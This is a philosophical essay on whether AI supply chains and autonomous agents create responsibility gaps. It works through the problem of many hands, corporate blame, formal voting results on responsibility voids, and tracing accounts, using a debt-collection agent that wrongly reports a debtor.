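The collection firm could follow his advice by putting a named employee in charge of the handover between the letting company's agent and its own, with the power to stop it. That employee would be an obvious person to ask about the woman who lost her mortgage offer. But the letting company controls half of the handover, and the employee may have no right to see its records. Only a regulator or a contract between the firms could give an overseer authority over both. Appointing an overseer would not remove Thompson's remainder either. An overseer who neglected the job would be to blame for that, but the fault might still seem small beside a large harm.

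### Nissenbaum's four barriers in AI supply chains

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability because institutions everywhere were delegating important functions to them. She identified four barriers to accountability. The first is many hands. The second is bugs, which developers can excuse as unavoidable. The third is the computer as scapegoat, when people blame a machine as if it were a moral actor. The fourth is ownership without liability, when companies own software but deny responsibility for what it does. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers for machine learning in 2022. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, her concern was answerability, which people tend to overlook when they think only about who must pay.

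All four apply to AI supply chains today, though some have changed. The problem of many hands has become more serious because the contributors now often work for different companies. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) lists engineers, data curators, executives, procurement officers, regulators and users, and attributes responsibility gaps to institutional fragmentation rather than to doubt about whether machines are agents.

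Blaming bugs has become a more believable excuse. When a conventional program misidentifies someone, a programmer can usually find the faulty line, but a trained model can make the same mistake even if every line of its code is correct. No amount of training will eliminate such errors completely. But the fact that some errors are unavoidable does not mean that the model had to make as many as it did, or that the developer had to sell it for identifying people.

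It is easier to blame a computer when it can write a fluent explanation of what it did. Participants in the survey about an autonomous weapon were quite willing to blame the weapon itself. Blame can also fall on a person instead. A 2026 AIhub commentary discusses the "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a position that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. A clerk who approves an agent's reports might be in that position. Blaming either the agent or the clerk overlooks the people who decided how the two would work together.

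Ownership without liability is a common arrangement, though how far it still applies depends on contracts and each country's laws. A developer can rent out access to a model while keeping the model on its own computers, so the customer cannot inspect or retrain it. If the contract also makes the customer liable for errors, the developer has the least to lose from them even though it has the most control over the model.

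### Whether a supply chain meets the definition

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands more strictly than Thompson did. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they say it occurs when one can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not any of the individuals in it. If one individual is responsible, it is an ordinary case of blame, even though many people were involved. If the collective isn't responsible either, the outcome may be an accident.

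Suppose the collection agent came from a longer supply chain:

| Participant | What it did | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Sold records of names and addresses for training | Some records had no date of birth |
| Model developer | Trained a model to match names to people | Matches were unreliable without a date of birth |
| Integrator | Built the collection agent around the model | The agent accepted lists in any format |
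| Deployer (the collection firm) | Tested the agent on its own complete records and put it to use | It did well in those tests |
| User (a clerk at the letting company) | Uploaded the list of tenants in arrears | The list had no dates of birth |

The woman's false report occurred only because matches were unreliable without dates of birth and this list had none. The developer knew the first fact and the clerk knew the second, but nobody knew both. If we also assume, generously, that nobody was careless in failing to find out, then no individual meets the knowledge condition, and the second half of the definition holds.

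The first half is harder to satisfy. Together the participants had the information needed to prevent the report, but that does not by itself make them a collective that can be responsible for it. Van de Poel and his co-authors recognize three kinds of collective: organised groups, people engaged in joint action, and what they call occasional collections. An occasional collection has no shared aim, but one can reasonably expect its members to organise themselves to prevent harm or do good. The supply chain could only be an occasional collection, because it is not an organised group and its members are not acting jointly in any strong sense. The data supplier may never have heard of the letting company.

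If it was reasonable to expect these participants to set up a way of passing on warnings, then somebody at the developer or the integrator should presumably have suggested one, and is to blame for not doing so. If it was not reasonable, the participants are not even an occasional collection. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* makes a similar objection to the idea that a random collection of people can be responsible. Each person may be responsible for failing to do her part, but there is no further entity that could also be responsible.

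One reply is that any single suggestion would have been futile because the others would have ignored it, and that this excuses each participant but not the group. That might be true of thousands of firms that share a piece of free software, but it is less plausible for five participants linked by contracts. The strict definition therefore seems to fit people within a company better than companies in a supply chain. Many writers use a looser definition. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* quotes van de Poel and Zwart, who describe the problem as "attributing or allocating individual responsibility in collective settings". This easily covers the supply chain, but it also covers cases in which someone is responsible and investigators can't tell who.

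A small change to the example can change the answer. If the developer's warning had reached an engineer at the integrator, who ignored it because a required date field would have annoyed customers, that engineer would be to blame and there would be no problem of many hands in either firm. The answer also depends on the kind of responsibility in question. Van de Poel and his co-authors describe five versions of the problem, one each for accountability, blame, liability, obligation and virtue.

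### Testing the reduction of AI gaps to older problems

*Uncovering the Gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2024) and the full article, *Uncovering the gap* (2025), argue that AI responsibility gaps are not a separate kind of problem. The argument starts from the claim that these gaps depend on a failure of the control condition, and in particular on what kind of agent an AI system is. It covers three possibilities: a system might be a moral agent that can bear responsibility, a moral agent that cannot, or not a moral agent at all.

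If the system can bear responsibility, Llorca Albareda thinks we should understand it as a responsible collective agent, as some philosophers understand a company. In both other cases, the responsibility gap reduces to the problem of many hands. The reasoning appears to be that if the machine cannot be responsible, only people can be, and the remaining difficulty is the familiar one of finding them among everyone who contributed. AI then adds fairly little that is new, namely more things to be responsible for, such as large databases and the criteria used in training, and many more systems in many more places.

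*The Start Button Problem* takes the opposite view, that AI agency is unquestionably the cause of the gap. Matthias himself has since given some support to Llorca Albareda's side. He told The Irish Times (2023) that societies already had a much bigger responsibility gap than the one AI creates, and that people are used to daily events for which nobody has to answer.

A case involving only one person is a good test of this view. Suppose a farmer writes a program that learns by trial and error when to open the sluice gates on her land. She collects the data, trains the program on her own computer and runs it alone. She tests it for a winter and limits how much water it can release. One night, after an unusual sequence of gate movements, it sends water down a disused drain that appears on no map, flooding a neighbour's cellar. She had no reason to expect anything of the kind. A farmhand who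 had opened the same gates without looking where the water went would have been to blame. Provided the program has at least minimal agency, this is a responsibility gap on the conditions that Da Silva takes from Himmelreich, even though only one person was involved.

Llorca Albareda could reply that she was not alone, since other people wrote the software library she used and made her computer. They did contribute, but telling her everything they knew would not have helped her. The unpredictability that Matthias described would be the same even if she had also built the computer.

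A better reply is that she is responsible because she chose to leave the gates to a program that learns. This may be right if she could foresee that kind of flood. But then there was no gap to explain as a problem of many hands.

The reduction doesn't account for the unpredictability of something that one person has trained. Someone who trains a dog alone faces this too, so it isn't peculiar to computers. In AI it may rarely occur on its own, since most commercial systems come out of long supply chains, where the two problems can occur together. One can tell them apart by asking whether sharing information would have prevented the harm. In the debt case it would have, because the developer and the clerk each had half of what they needed. In the farmer's case nobody had anything useful to share. Better communication between firms can help prevent failures like the one in the debt case, while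 failures like the farmer's call for more testing or tighter limits on what the system can do.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies the idea of many hands to multi-agent systems, and holds that the problem arises when many agents interact to reach a collective action. This stretches Thompson's term, which refers to people who could each be responsible. If AI agents cannot be responsible, a company that replaces ten clerks with ten agents has fewer hands in his sense, and fewer people who might notice a wrong name. The people who set up the agents may still pose a problem of many hands, but the number of agents does not show that they do.

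### Holding the organisation itself responsible

Perhaps the company can be responsible even if nobody in it is. Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that this can happen, and *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) reports that he calls it the "problem of no hands". Da Silva borrows Pettit's image of a "deficit" in the moral "accounting books". If we blame only individuals, the total blame falls short of what the harm seems to warrant, and blaming the organisation makes up the difference.

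On Pettit's account, an agent is fit to be held responsible when it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge them on the evidence, and has enough control to act on its judgement. He argues that a well-organised company can meet all three conditions. Suppose one team at a model developer records that the model confuses people with similar names, and another decides what warnings customers receive. Neither team has the other's information. The company had a procedure for combining such information but let it lapse. It had the evidence and control that its employees individually lacked, so it seems fair to blame the company.

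This view remains controversial. *Corporate Weakness of Will* describes a long-running debate in business ethics over whether it is ever appropriate to blame corporations themselves. Braham and van Hees think that Pettit, like Thompson, concludes too quickly that individual responsibility falls short. Part of the dispute is about how a group can reach a decision that few of its members support. Formal work on voting and responsibility voids examines this question.

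Thompson thinks that governments can fine an organisation without settling whether it is a moral agent. He reports two practical arguments that defenders make for targeting the organisation: doing so avoids blaming individuals unfairly, and the organisation is best able to pay compensation and carry out reforms. These arguments are persuasive for liability but less so for blame, since a fine on something that cannot be at fault amounts to a price for causing harm.

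Thompson's main objection is that individuals may escape blame. If only the organisation is responsible, then its members are either all equally blameworthy or all excused. A supervisor who ignored complaints about mistaken identity would be no more to blame than the clerk who passed them on. People also have less reason to act on a complaint if they expect the company to bear the consequences. But Pettit's view does not commit him to any of this, because a company and its supervisor can both be at fault for the same harm. Thompson accepts corporate penalties and objects only to holding the company alone responsible.

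Corporate responsibility is also less useful when a harm arises from how several companies interact. *Find the Gap* notes that the many diverse organisations that typically enable and deploy autonomous systems lack the collective identity that some accounts of group responsibility require. If all the companies in the debt case had reasonable procedures, blaming each company is no fairer than blaming each employee.

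Christian List extended the idea to machines in 2021. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his proposal as treating some AI entities as similar to group agents and giving them a form of moral and legal responsibility, which would remove the gap. Companies and AI systems are both non-human, and both can pursue goals and do things that no individual human decided on. If a company can be responsible because it meets conditions like Pettit's, it would be arbitrary to exclude an AI system that met them just because it is not human. This argument does not show that the collection agent meets those conditions.

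The comparison fails because a company consists of people who can read a complaint, feel ashamed of it, lose a bonus over it and rewrite the procedure, so blaming the company can change what it does. The collection agent has no such members, and the firm could "punish" it by deleting it and then start another copy the same afternoon. The worry about individuals escaping blame is therefore more serious for machines than for companies. If the law let a firm name its agent as the culprit, the firm would have the kind of scapegoat Nissenbaum described. List would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had built them to function as moral agents or if someone had arranged to take on the liability. The second condition would at least ensure that there was someone to compensate the woman who lost her mortgage offer.

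## Formal results on group decisions for which no member is responsible

Suppose three reviewers vote on whether their company should release a debt-collection agent. Two approvals are enough, and all three approve. The agent then reports the wrong people to credit bureaus. No reviewer could have prevented the release by changing only her own vote, because the other two approvals would have been enough. If people are responsible only for what they could have prevented, no reviewer is responsible for the release. In formal work, a group outcome for which no member is responsible is called a responsibility void.

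This void disappears under a different test of causation. Braham and van Hees's *Voids or Fragmentation* uses the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test from legal theory. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that act. The approvals of A and B were enough for a release, and neither was enough alone, so both are causes. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C, so the test identifies all three reviewers, much as Thompson's adjusted test identifies both managers who order the same launch. A reviewer who voted no would not be a cause, because any set that was sufficient with her vote would be sufficient without it.

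Braham and van Hees set three conditions for responsibility. The first is that the person was a cause of the outcome. The second is agency, which means roughly that the person can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong. A sleepwalker who makes a mess fails this condition. The third is avoidance, which means that the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a cause of the outcome. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking his life had no reasonable alternative.

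Suppose A thought each of the others had an independent 90% chance of approving. If she approves, she has only a 1% chance of not contributing to a release, because both of the others would have to reject it. If she rejects, she is certain not to contribute. She is responsible because she had this better alternative, even though rejecting would not have stopped the release. Braham and van Hees assume that everyone has the relevant knowledge, so their conditions would not show that A was to blame if someone had given her false test results.

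### Releasing a system that most reviewers oppose

A harder case arises when the reviewers vote on the reasons for a release and not on the release itself. Suppose the company releases an agent whenever one majority finds that it passed its tests and another finds that the monitoring is adequate. The reviewers judge as follows:

| Reviewer | Did it pass its tests? | Is the monitoring adequate? | Own view on release |
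|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | For |
| B | Yes | No | Against |
| C | No | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Against |

The company releases the agent, although two of its three reviewers think that it should not. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Any one of the three could have blocked the release. A could have changed either vote, B could have voted that the agent failed its tests, and C could have voted that the monitoring was inadequate. But B believed that the agent had passed, and had already voted no on monitoring, her only concern. C's position was the reverse. B and C could each have stopped the release only by voting against their own judgement. The same is true of A, but she wanted the release, so she is the obvious person to question if it goes badly. Whether she is to blame depends on how carefully she reached her two conclusions.

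Pettit used a version in which nobody supports the outcome, which requires at least three questions. With two, each passes only if fewer than half the reviewers reject it, so the objectors can't include everybody. If the company also asks whether the training data were lawful, and each reviewer rejects a different requirement, all three requirements pass by two votes to one even though all three reviewers oppose the release. Pettit concludes that none of them can be held responsible.

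Braham and van Hees call this a "normative void" because it arises only if we treat voting against one's own judgement as unacceptable. They think such voting is a reasonable alternative, in which case B and C could have avoided contributing and are responsible after all.

This is plausible when a vote only expresses a preference, but a safety reviewer's vote is also a finding that other people rely on. If B records that the agent failed tests she thinks it passed, engineers may spend weeks looking for a fault that doesn't exist, and it seems wrong to blame her for refusing to do that. But she may have had a better option, which was to point out that the rule was about to release an agent most reviewers opposed and ask for a direct vote, which would have gone two to one against release. If she could have done this but kept quiet, she had a reasonable alternative that didn't require misreporting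 anything. If the company gave her no way to object, it is better to ask who wrote the rule and whether they knew it could have this result.

### Why avoiding voids leads to fragmentation

Even when somebody is responsible, different people may be responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation and illustrate it with a hiring committee. A release committee with three options works the same way. Suppose the chair votes for a full release, another member for a limited trial and a third for no release. The chair's vote breaks the tie, so the agent is released to everyone.

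The member who wanted a limited trial is partly responsible for the agent's release, because her vote counted towards some kind of release and a vote for no release would not have. She isn't responsible for the lack of limits, since she did her best to secure them. The member who wanted no release isn't responsible for the release, but he is partly responsible for the lack of limits, because he could have voted for them. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the decision. It may seem unfair to hold the most cautious member partly responsible for the missing limits. Braham and van Hees similarly conclude that people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida in 2000 share responsibility for George W. Bush's victory, though most of them much preferred Al Gore to Bush.

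Braham and van Hees prove that when there are at least three possible outcomes, a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, meaning one person who can impose any outcome whatever the others do. The proof starts from a procedure with neither problem, in which anyone responsible for one feature of an outcome is responsible for all of them. A person "backs" an outcome if she makes the choice most likely to contribute to it. Braham and van Hees assume that backing an outcome is also her best way to avoid contributing to its rejection, so she is never responsible for the rejection of an outcome she backs.

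If everyone backs x, then x must win, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for its losing. So everyone together can secure x. Take the smallest group that can secure x whatever anyone else does, and suppose it has several members. Let one of them, Maria, back y while the rest of the group backs x and everyone outside it backs z. No fourth outcome can win, because each person would lack responsibility for one of its features, and therefore for all of them.

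The proof rules out x and z using an earlier step, which showed that a group that gets its way when everyone else backs something different can get its way whatever the others do. If z won, the outsiders could force z on a group that can force x, which is impossible. If x won, the group would not need Maria, so it would not have been the smallest. So y wins, and Maria can force it alone. By a similar argument, she can also force x alone, which contradicts the assumption that the group needed several members. So for each outcome, one person can force it alone. This must be the same person every time, because two people can't force different outcomes at once.

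The theorem guarantees only that some combination of choices will produce a void or fragmentation, and this combination may never occur in practice. It also allows any feature of an outcome to matter, however trivial. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids or a dictator, though they admit it makes blame harder to compare. To say how much more responsible the chair is than her colleagues, someone has to weigh the agent's release against the lack of limits, and anyone who wants to escape blame can dispute the weights.

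A company can ensure that someone can answer for a harmful release, without having a dictator, by giving one safety officer a veto. No release could go ahead unless she allowed it, but she wouldn't be a dictator, because she couldn't impose a release or a limited trial. She would meet the control condition for every harmful release, though not necessarily the knowledge condition.

### Decisions taken in turn

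Reviewers often decide one after another. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies procedures in which each participant acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones did. Its test for responsibility is stricter than that of Braham and van Hees. A participant is responsible for a harm only if she had an action that would have prevented it whatever the later participants did. A gap occurs when there is a harm and nobody meets this test. Diffusion occurs when more than one participant meets it. Jiang and Naumov also want to avoid diffusion, because each responsible participant can blame the others or leave it to them to act.

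In one example, the judges at a dance competition disqualify a team unless its one woman and at least one of its two men wear the same colour. If all three choose their costumes at once and neither man matches the woman, there is a responsibility gap, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. If she chooses first, either man can match her, so both men are responsible.

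A responsibility gap can remain even when members act in turn. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it, and the board decides first. If the board refuses, the governor cannot grant clemency, but the board could not have guaranteed it either, because the governor might have refused. The vote on the collection agent has the same problem. Once A and B have approved the agent, C cannot change the result. A could not have guaranteed a rejection because B and C could still have approved the agent, and B could not have guaranteed one because C could still have approved it.

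Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, ask who is responsible for the gap in such cases. They describe second-order responsibility as "responsibility for the fact that no one is accountable". If a conference fails to review a paper because the chair never assigned it to anyone, no reviewer is responsible for the failure, but the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer. If the chair fell ill and nobody replaced her, there is a second-order gap, and one can ask who was responsible for that gap.

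By this standard the clemency board is second-order responsible. If it had supported clemency, the governor would have made the final decision and would have been responsible for refusing. A and B are also second-order responsible for the release, because if either had rejected the agent, any release would have needed the approval of a later reviewer who could have stopped it. Jiang and Naumov say that higher-order responsibility avoids the diffusion of blaming a whole group. It does in their example of factories polluting a river, but here two people are second-order responsible.

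They also prove that if n participants each act once, and some combination of their actions would have avoided the harm, then someone is always responsible at some order from one to n. This offers limited reassurance because the test concerns only what people could have done, so it would find someone responsible even if nobody had reason to expect the harm. The test is more useful before a harm than after one, for identifying who could ensure that a later participant has the power to prevent it.

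Both papers examine how hard it is to check a procedure for these problems. Three reviewers who vote yes or no can produce only eight combinations of votes, which anyone can check by hand, but thirty reviewers can produce over a billion. A written rule may be short even when the full table of outcomes would be enormous, so Jiang and Naumov study how hard it is to check the rule.

A procedure has no responsibility gaps if, for every way that harm can occur, some participant had an action that would have prevented it for every choice by later participants. This condition goes from "every" to "some" and back to "every". Jiang and Naumov show that checking it is Π3-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem with that three-part pattern. Checking for diffusion has a simpler pattern, from "every" to "some", and is Π2-complete. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false,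 no program can do either check quickly for all large procedures.

Checking that a rule avoids both gaps and diffusion is only as hard as checking for diffusion alone. For exactly one person to be responsible for each harm, the first person able to guarantee safety must settle whether harm occurs, whatever she does. Otherwise a later participant could become responsible too. Checking that nothing afterwards can change the result is easier than looking for gaps in general. Each further order of responsibility adds two more switches between "every" and "some" to the condition being checked, so Jiang and Naumov find that checking for second-order gaps follows a five-part pattern of alternating "every" and "some".

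These results describe the worst case, and some large procedures are easy to check. If the last person to act can always veto a release, there is no responsibility gap for harmful releases, however many people or AI agents acted before her. But a company that lets dozens of agents approve one another's work under complicated rules should not expect a general-purpose program to determine whether someone will always be responsible.

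### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint, claim that once AI agents become independent enough, no system for assigning responsibility to individuals can work. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which may go to people or AI agents, and require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions changed the probability of the outcome can have a share.
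- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome given what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must reach some minimum size.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions: how far it acts without human approval, and how far it forms beliefs independently of its supervisor. Their theorem concerns feedback loops that include both people and AI agents, such as a diagnostic system that advises a doctor and adapts to her response. Suppose the smallest such loop has n members and λ is the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in these loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the loop has some outcomes that nobody outside it affects and nobody inside it can foresee with a probability above 1 − λ. The members' shares of responsibility can then add up to at most n(1 − λ).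 If λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, this total is below 100% and the axioms contradict one another, even without non-vacuity.

For a loop of three, the threshold is two-thirds. In an invented example of a trading firm, the lowest autonomy is 0.621, which is below the threshold, so the shares of responsibility can total up to 113.7% and the axioms can hold. If the lowest autonomy rose to 0.7, the shares could total at most 90%, and at least a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody.

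The same axioms conflict in a case with no AI and no feedback loop. A man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, killing him. The man acted alone, so under the completeness axiom he bears all the responsibility. But the probability of death was only one in six when he pulled the trigger, so under the foreseeability axiom he bears at most a sixth of it. He is obviously fully responsible, so the foreseeability axiom must be wrong. The case also refutes Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that the axioms can always be satisfied when there is no feedback loop. Their argument assumes that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 100%, but here the total is only one in six.

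Real institutions do not limit responsibility in this way. The collection agent's error rate is one in 500, so the axiom would limit the manager's responsibility for a false match to 0.2%.

Completeness is no more realistic, because neither liability nor blame has to add up to 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga support completeness by citing joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But if three defendants are each liable for the whole, their shares add up to 300%. Blame can also exceed 100%, since three reviewers who knowingly approve a dangerous agent can each be fully to blame. It can also total zero, since nobody is to blame for a storm.

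Satisfying the axioms would not guarantee that people were responsible either. In the trading example, no member of the loop can have more than 37.9% of the responsibility. If two of the three members are AI agents, together they must have at least 62.1%, although neither can pay compensation or feel blame.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their result on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this test checks only the model's internal consistency, and that nobody has yet used the model to measure autonomy in real deployments.

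The most serious problem is that the theorem gives no share of responsibility to anyone outside the loop. According to the proof, an outsider's action doesn't alter the rules that members of the loop follow. But it can alter the information they apply those rules to, and a manager who sets up the loop chooses its members. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that organisations limit the agents' autonomy, or stop them from adapting to reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. These are sensible precautions, and the people who can take them are mostly managers and engineers outside the loop.

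## The view that ordinary standards still find someone responsible

Many critics of the responsibility gap would blame the managers and engineers who choose a machine, set its limits and can switch it off. These critics agree that responsibility requires control and knowledge. But they think Matthias and Sparrow were wrong to conclude that nobody meets these conditions, because a person can be to blame for what a machine does without steering each of its actions.

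### Machines that act under supervision

In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California. The crash injured no one, and Google accepted "some responsibility". In May a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a lorry that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible", though it also promised better sensors. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that some human is almost always responsible in such cases, and that the difficulty lies in deciding which one.

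Nyholm counts a self-driving car as an agent because it pursues goals, follows traffic rules and defers to people who can stop it or rewrite its software. But it does not choose where to go, and it cannot discuss the reasons for what it does. He compares it to a small child raking leaves because her father told her to. Unlike a child playing with her toys, who acts on her own even if her father is watching, she is taking part in something her father started and oversees, although she does most of the raking. If an adult recruits a child to rob a bank, we blame the adult, even if the child holds the gun.

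Nyholm agrees that unpredictability alone does not create a gap, because someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is plainly responsible for the harm it does. He thinks that for a gap to arise, the machine would also have to act independently of people in some strong sense, and that current cars and military robots do not act this way.

To find the responsible humans, he suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who broadly understands how it works. For a military robot, most of these people may be in the same chain of command. In the debt-collection case, however, the collection firm set the goal and can stop the agent, the developer understands the model best, and the woman who lost her mortgage offer may be the first to notice the false report.

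Nyholm admits that such cases are very difficult and does not try to settle them. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that worries about gaps are still justified when several people are involved and have no obvious shared project. This criticism is fair, because Nyholm's list of questions includes no method for dividing responsibility among the people identified by using it. But uncertainty about how to divide blame between two firms does not mean that nobody is to blame.

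A more serious difficulty is that a company can appoint a supervisor without giving him the means to supervise. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that also rejects the gap, describes a soldier who must approve a drone's choice of target. A manufacturing fault makes the drone identify the wrong man, and the soldier, relying on its information, orders it to fire. On the chapter's account, he is still responsible, but less so than if he had shot the man with a pistol. Because the person with the final say may have the least information, the strength of Nyholm's argument depends on the quality of the supervision. He grants that real gaps could open if people lost the ability to stop or update their machines.

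### Control over a risk

Da Silva lists the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich among those who try to "dissolve" gaps by describing more carefully what people control. In 2019, Himmelreich accepted for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and he adopted a demanding definition of control. Under this definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation where she gave it and in none where she didn't.

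Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. She controlled whether a drone that might bomb the wrong people flew over the region, but not whether it bombed those soldiers. In slightly different circumstances, the same order would have led it to bomb someone else, or nobody.

Himmelreich compares her to a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer cannot control which one dies, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason.

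The comparison is not exact, because the killer guarantees a death, whereas the commander's patrol may harm nobody. It fits the collection firm better, because the firm's agent is practically certain to match someone wrongly over a month of use and cannot do so if it isn't run. The manager therefore controls whether somebody is wronged, even on Himmelreich's demanding definition of control. If she used the agent for a single match, she would be in the commander's position, with control over only a 0.2% risk.

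Someone can have control over a risk without being to blame for taking it. In another of Himmelreich's examples, the head of a mountain rescue team orders an attempt that everyone knows is dangerous, and both the injured climber and a ranger die. Others can ask her to justify the order, and perhaps she should apologise, but she may have been right to give it. Himmelreich counts this as responsibility because he uses the word for answerability as well as blame. His conclusion is therefore weaker than it first appears. Sparrow wanted to know whom we could try for a war crime, and a commander who has to explain why she took a risk is a candidate for trial only if she should not have taken it.

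### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

According to tracing theories, a person can be to blame for something she could not control at the time if it resulted from an earlier choice she did control, such as a choice to take an unreasonable risk. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She cannot control the car when it hits him, but she knew she was liable to seizures, weighed that against her wish to drive, and chose to drive.

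The cyclist's injury has to come from the risk she ran. If a tyre had burst before the seizure began, her epilepsy would have had nothing to do with it.

The chapter goes further and claims that anyone who knowingly takes a risk is a fair candidate for punishment if the harm occurs. This seems too strong, because tracing supports blame only when the earlier choice was a bad one. Suppose the driver takes her medication, has had no seizure for ten years, and has a specialist's assurance that she is as safe as anyone else on the road. She still knows that a seizure is possible, just as every driver knows that a stroke is possible. If that knowledge were enough for blame, nobody could have a blameless accident. The chapter also suggests that the most obvious culprit for a self-driving car's crash is its occupant, which is hard to accept for similar reasons. If she chose the car because it crashes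 less often than she does, she has made cyclists safer.

Nyholm reports a related objection from Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. Everyone who uses an automated car imposes the same sort of risk, so if we hold responsible only those whose cars hit someone, we punish bad luck. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would spread the cost over all users through a tax or compulsory insurance. The objection is weaker when people have been careless. If two firms release the same untested agent and only one harms anybody, luck explains the difference, but both were careless. Himmelreich could say that both are responsible for the risk, and that the unlucky firm differs only in having a victim to answer to.

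Tracing applies straightforwardly to the manager of the collection firm if she released the agent without protection against errors she knew about. Suppose she knew that it confused people with similar names but left out a date-of-birth check because the check slowed collections. Weeks later, while she is on holiday, the agent reports the woman to a credit bureau. The manager did not know the woman's name and could not have intervened at the time, but neither fact excuses her, because she was at fault for releasing the agent without the check.

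### When nobody noticed the risk

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer apply a similar analysis to a wider range of alleged gaps. They distinguish between arguments based on unusual causal chains and arguments based on what people could know, and they think the causal arguments fail. They think many supposed gaps are cases of negligence, shared blame or uncertainty.

All of these could occur in the debt case. If the developer, the integrator and the firm each skipped a check, they are all still to blame, though they share it. If nobody can establish which of them had heard about the missing dates of birth, the uncertainty is about the facts.

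Negligence is harder to reconcile with the knowledge condition, because a negligent person typically did not notice the risk. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is culpable for negligence. Tracing helps if the engineer who overlooked the problem had earlier knowingly skipped the training that would have taught her to look for it. But she may have just forgotten to attend. Then we have to look further back, and we may never find a moment when she knew she was doing something wrong.

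In ordinary life, we blame a surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient, because counting the swabs was her job and she was able to do it. By the same standard, an engineer who never asked how an AI agent would handle a list without dates of birth is to blame if a competent colleague would have asked. A claimant might still be unable to prove this in court. The standard also requires a settled practice to compare the engineer with, which may not exist for a new kind of agent. In such cases, knowledge-based arguments for responsibility gaps keep some force.

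### The deployer who took every reasonable precaution

Suppose a second collection firm does everything right. Its agent reports a debtor only if the name, date of birth and a previous address all match. In independent tests, the agent made fewer mistakes than the firm's trained clerks. The firm reviews a sample of the agent's work and suspends any disputed report. The agent then misreads a reference number in a scanned letter as a date of birth, and reports a woman who owes nothing. Nobody had seen an error of this kind or had reason to test for it.

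Tracing fails here because every earlier choice was a good one. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that there may be a gap when nobody could foresee the consequences, and claims only that a lack of control does not create one by itself. Some critics are less cautious. Da Silva reports that Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage" because, he argues, the harm always results from the recklessness or malice of developers or users. But the second firm does not seem to have been reckless.

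A better reply is that there is no gap because nobody deserved blame. We would not blame a clerk who had taken equal care and been unlucky. But defenders of the gap can point out that a clerk who read a reference number as a birthday would almost certainly have been careless, whereas a machine can make that mistake while working as well as it ever does. So the woman has suffered something that would normally have been somebody's fault, but nobody is at fault here.

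Suppose the firm's clerks used to make forty false reports a month, thirty-five of them through carelessness, and the agent makes twenty, none of which is anyone's fault. The number of victims has halved, but the number with nobody to blame has risen from five to twenty. The critics can say that the twenty have no more reason to expect a culprit than the five did. This seems right about blame, but in saying it the critics accept the defenders' factual claim that replacing careless people with careful machines increases the number of harms for which nobody is to blame.

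Daniel Tigard replied in 2021 that we can hold people to account in ways other than blaming them. Da Silva summarises him as arguing that these other practices, such as asking people for their reasons, can deal with some apparent gaps. The second firm can tell the woman why it trusted the agent, what went wrong and what it has changed. Tigard's argument shows that the firm still owes her something, but not that anyone is to blame.

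### Control gaps and meaningful human control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp proposed in 2023 that the real problem is a control gap. A machine has one when it controls its own behaviour less well than it should and so poses more risk than is morally acceptable. If it then harms someone, the blame belongs to the people who designed, built or regulated it. If its risk was acceptable, the harm may be blameless, but Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that this leaves a responsibility gap. Of the two collection firms' agents, only the first firm's has a control gap.

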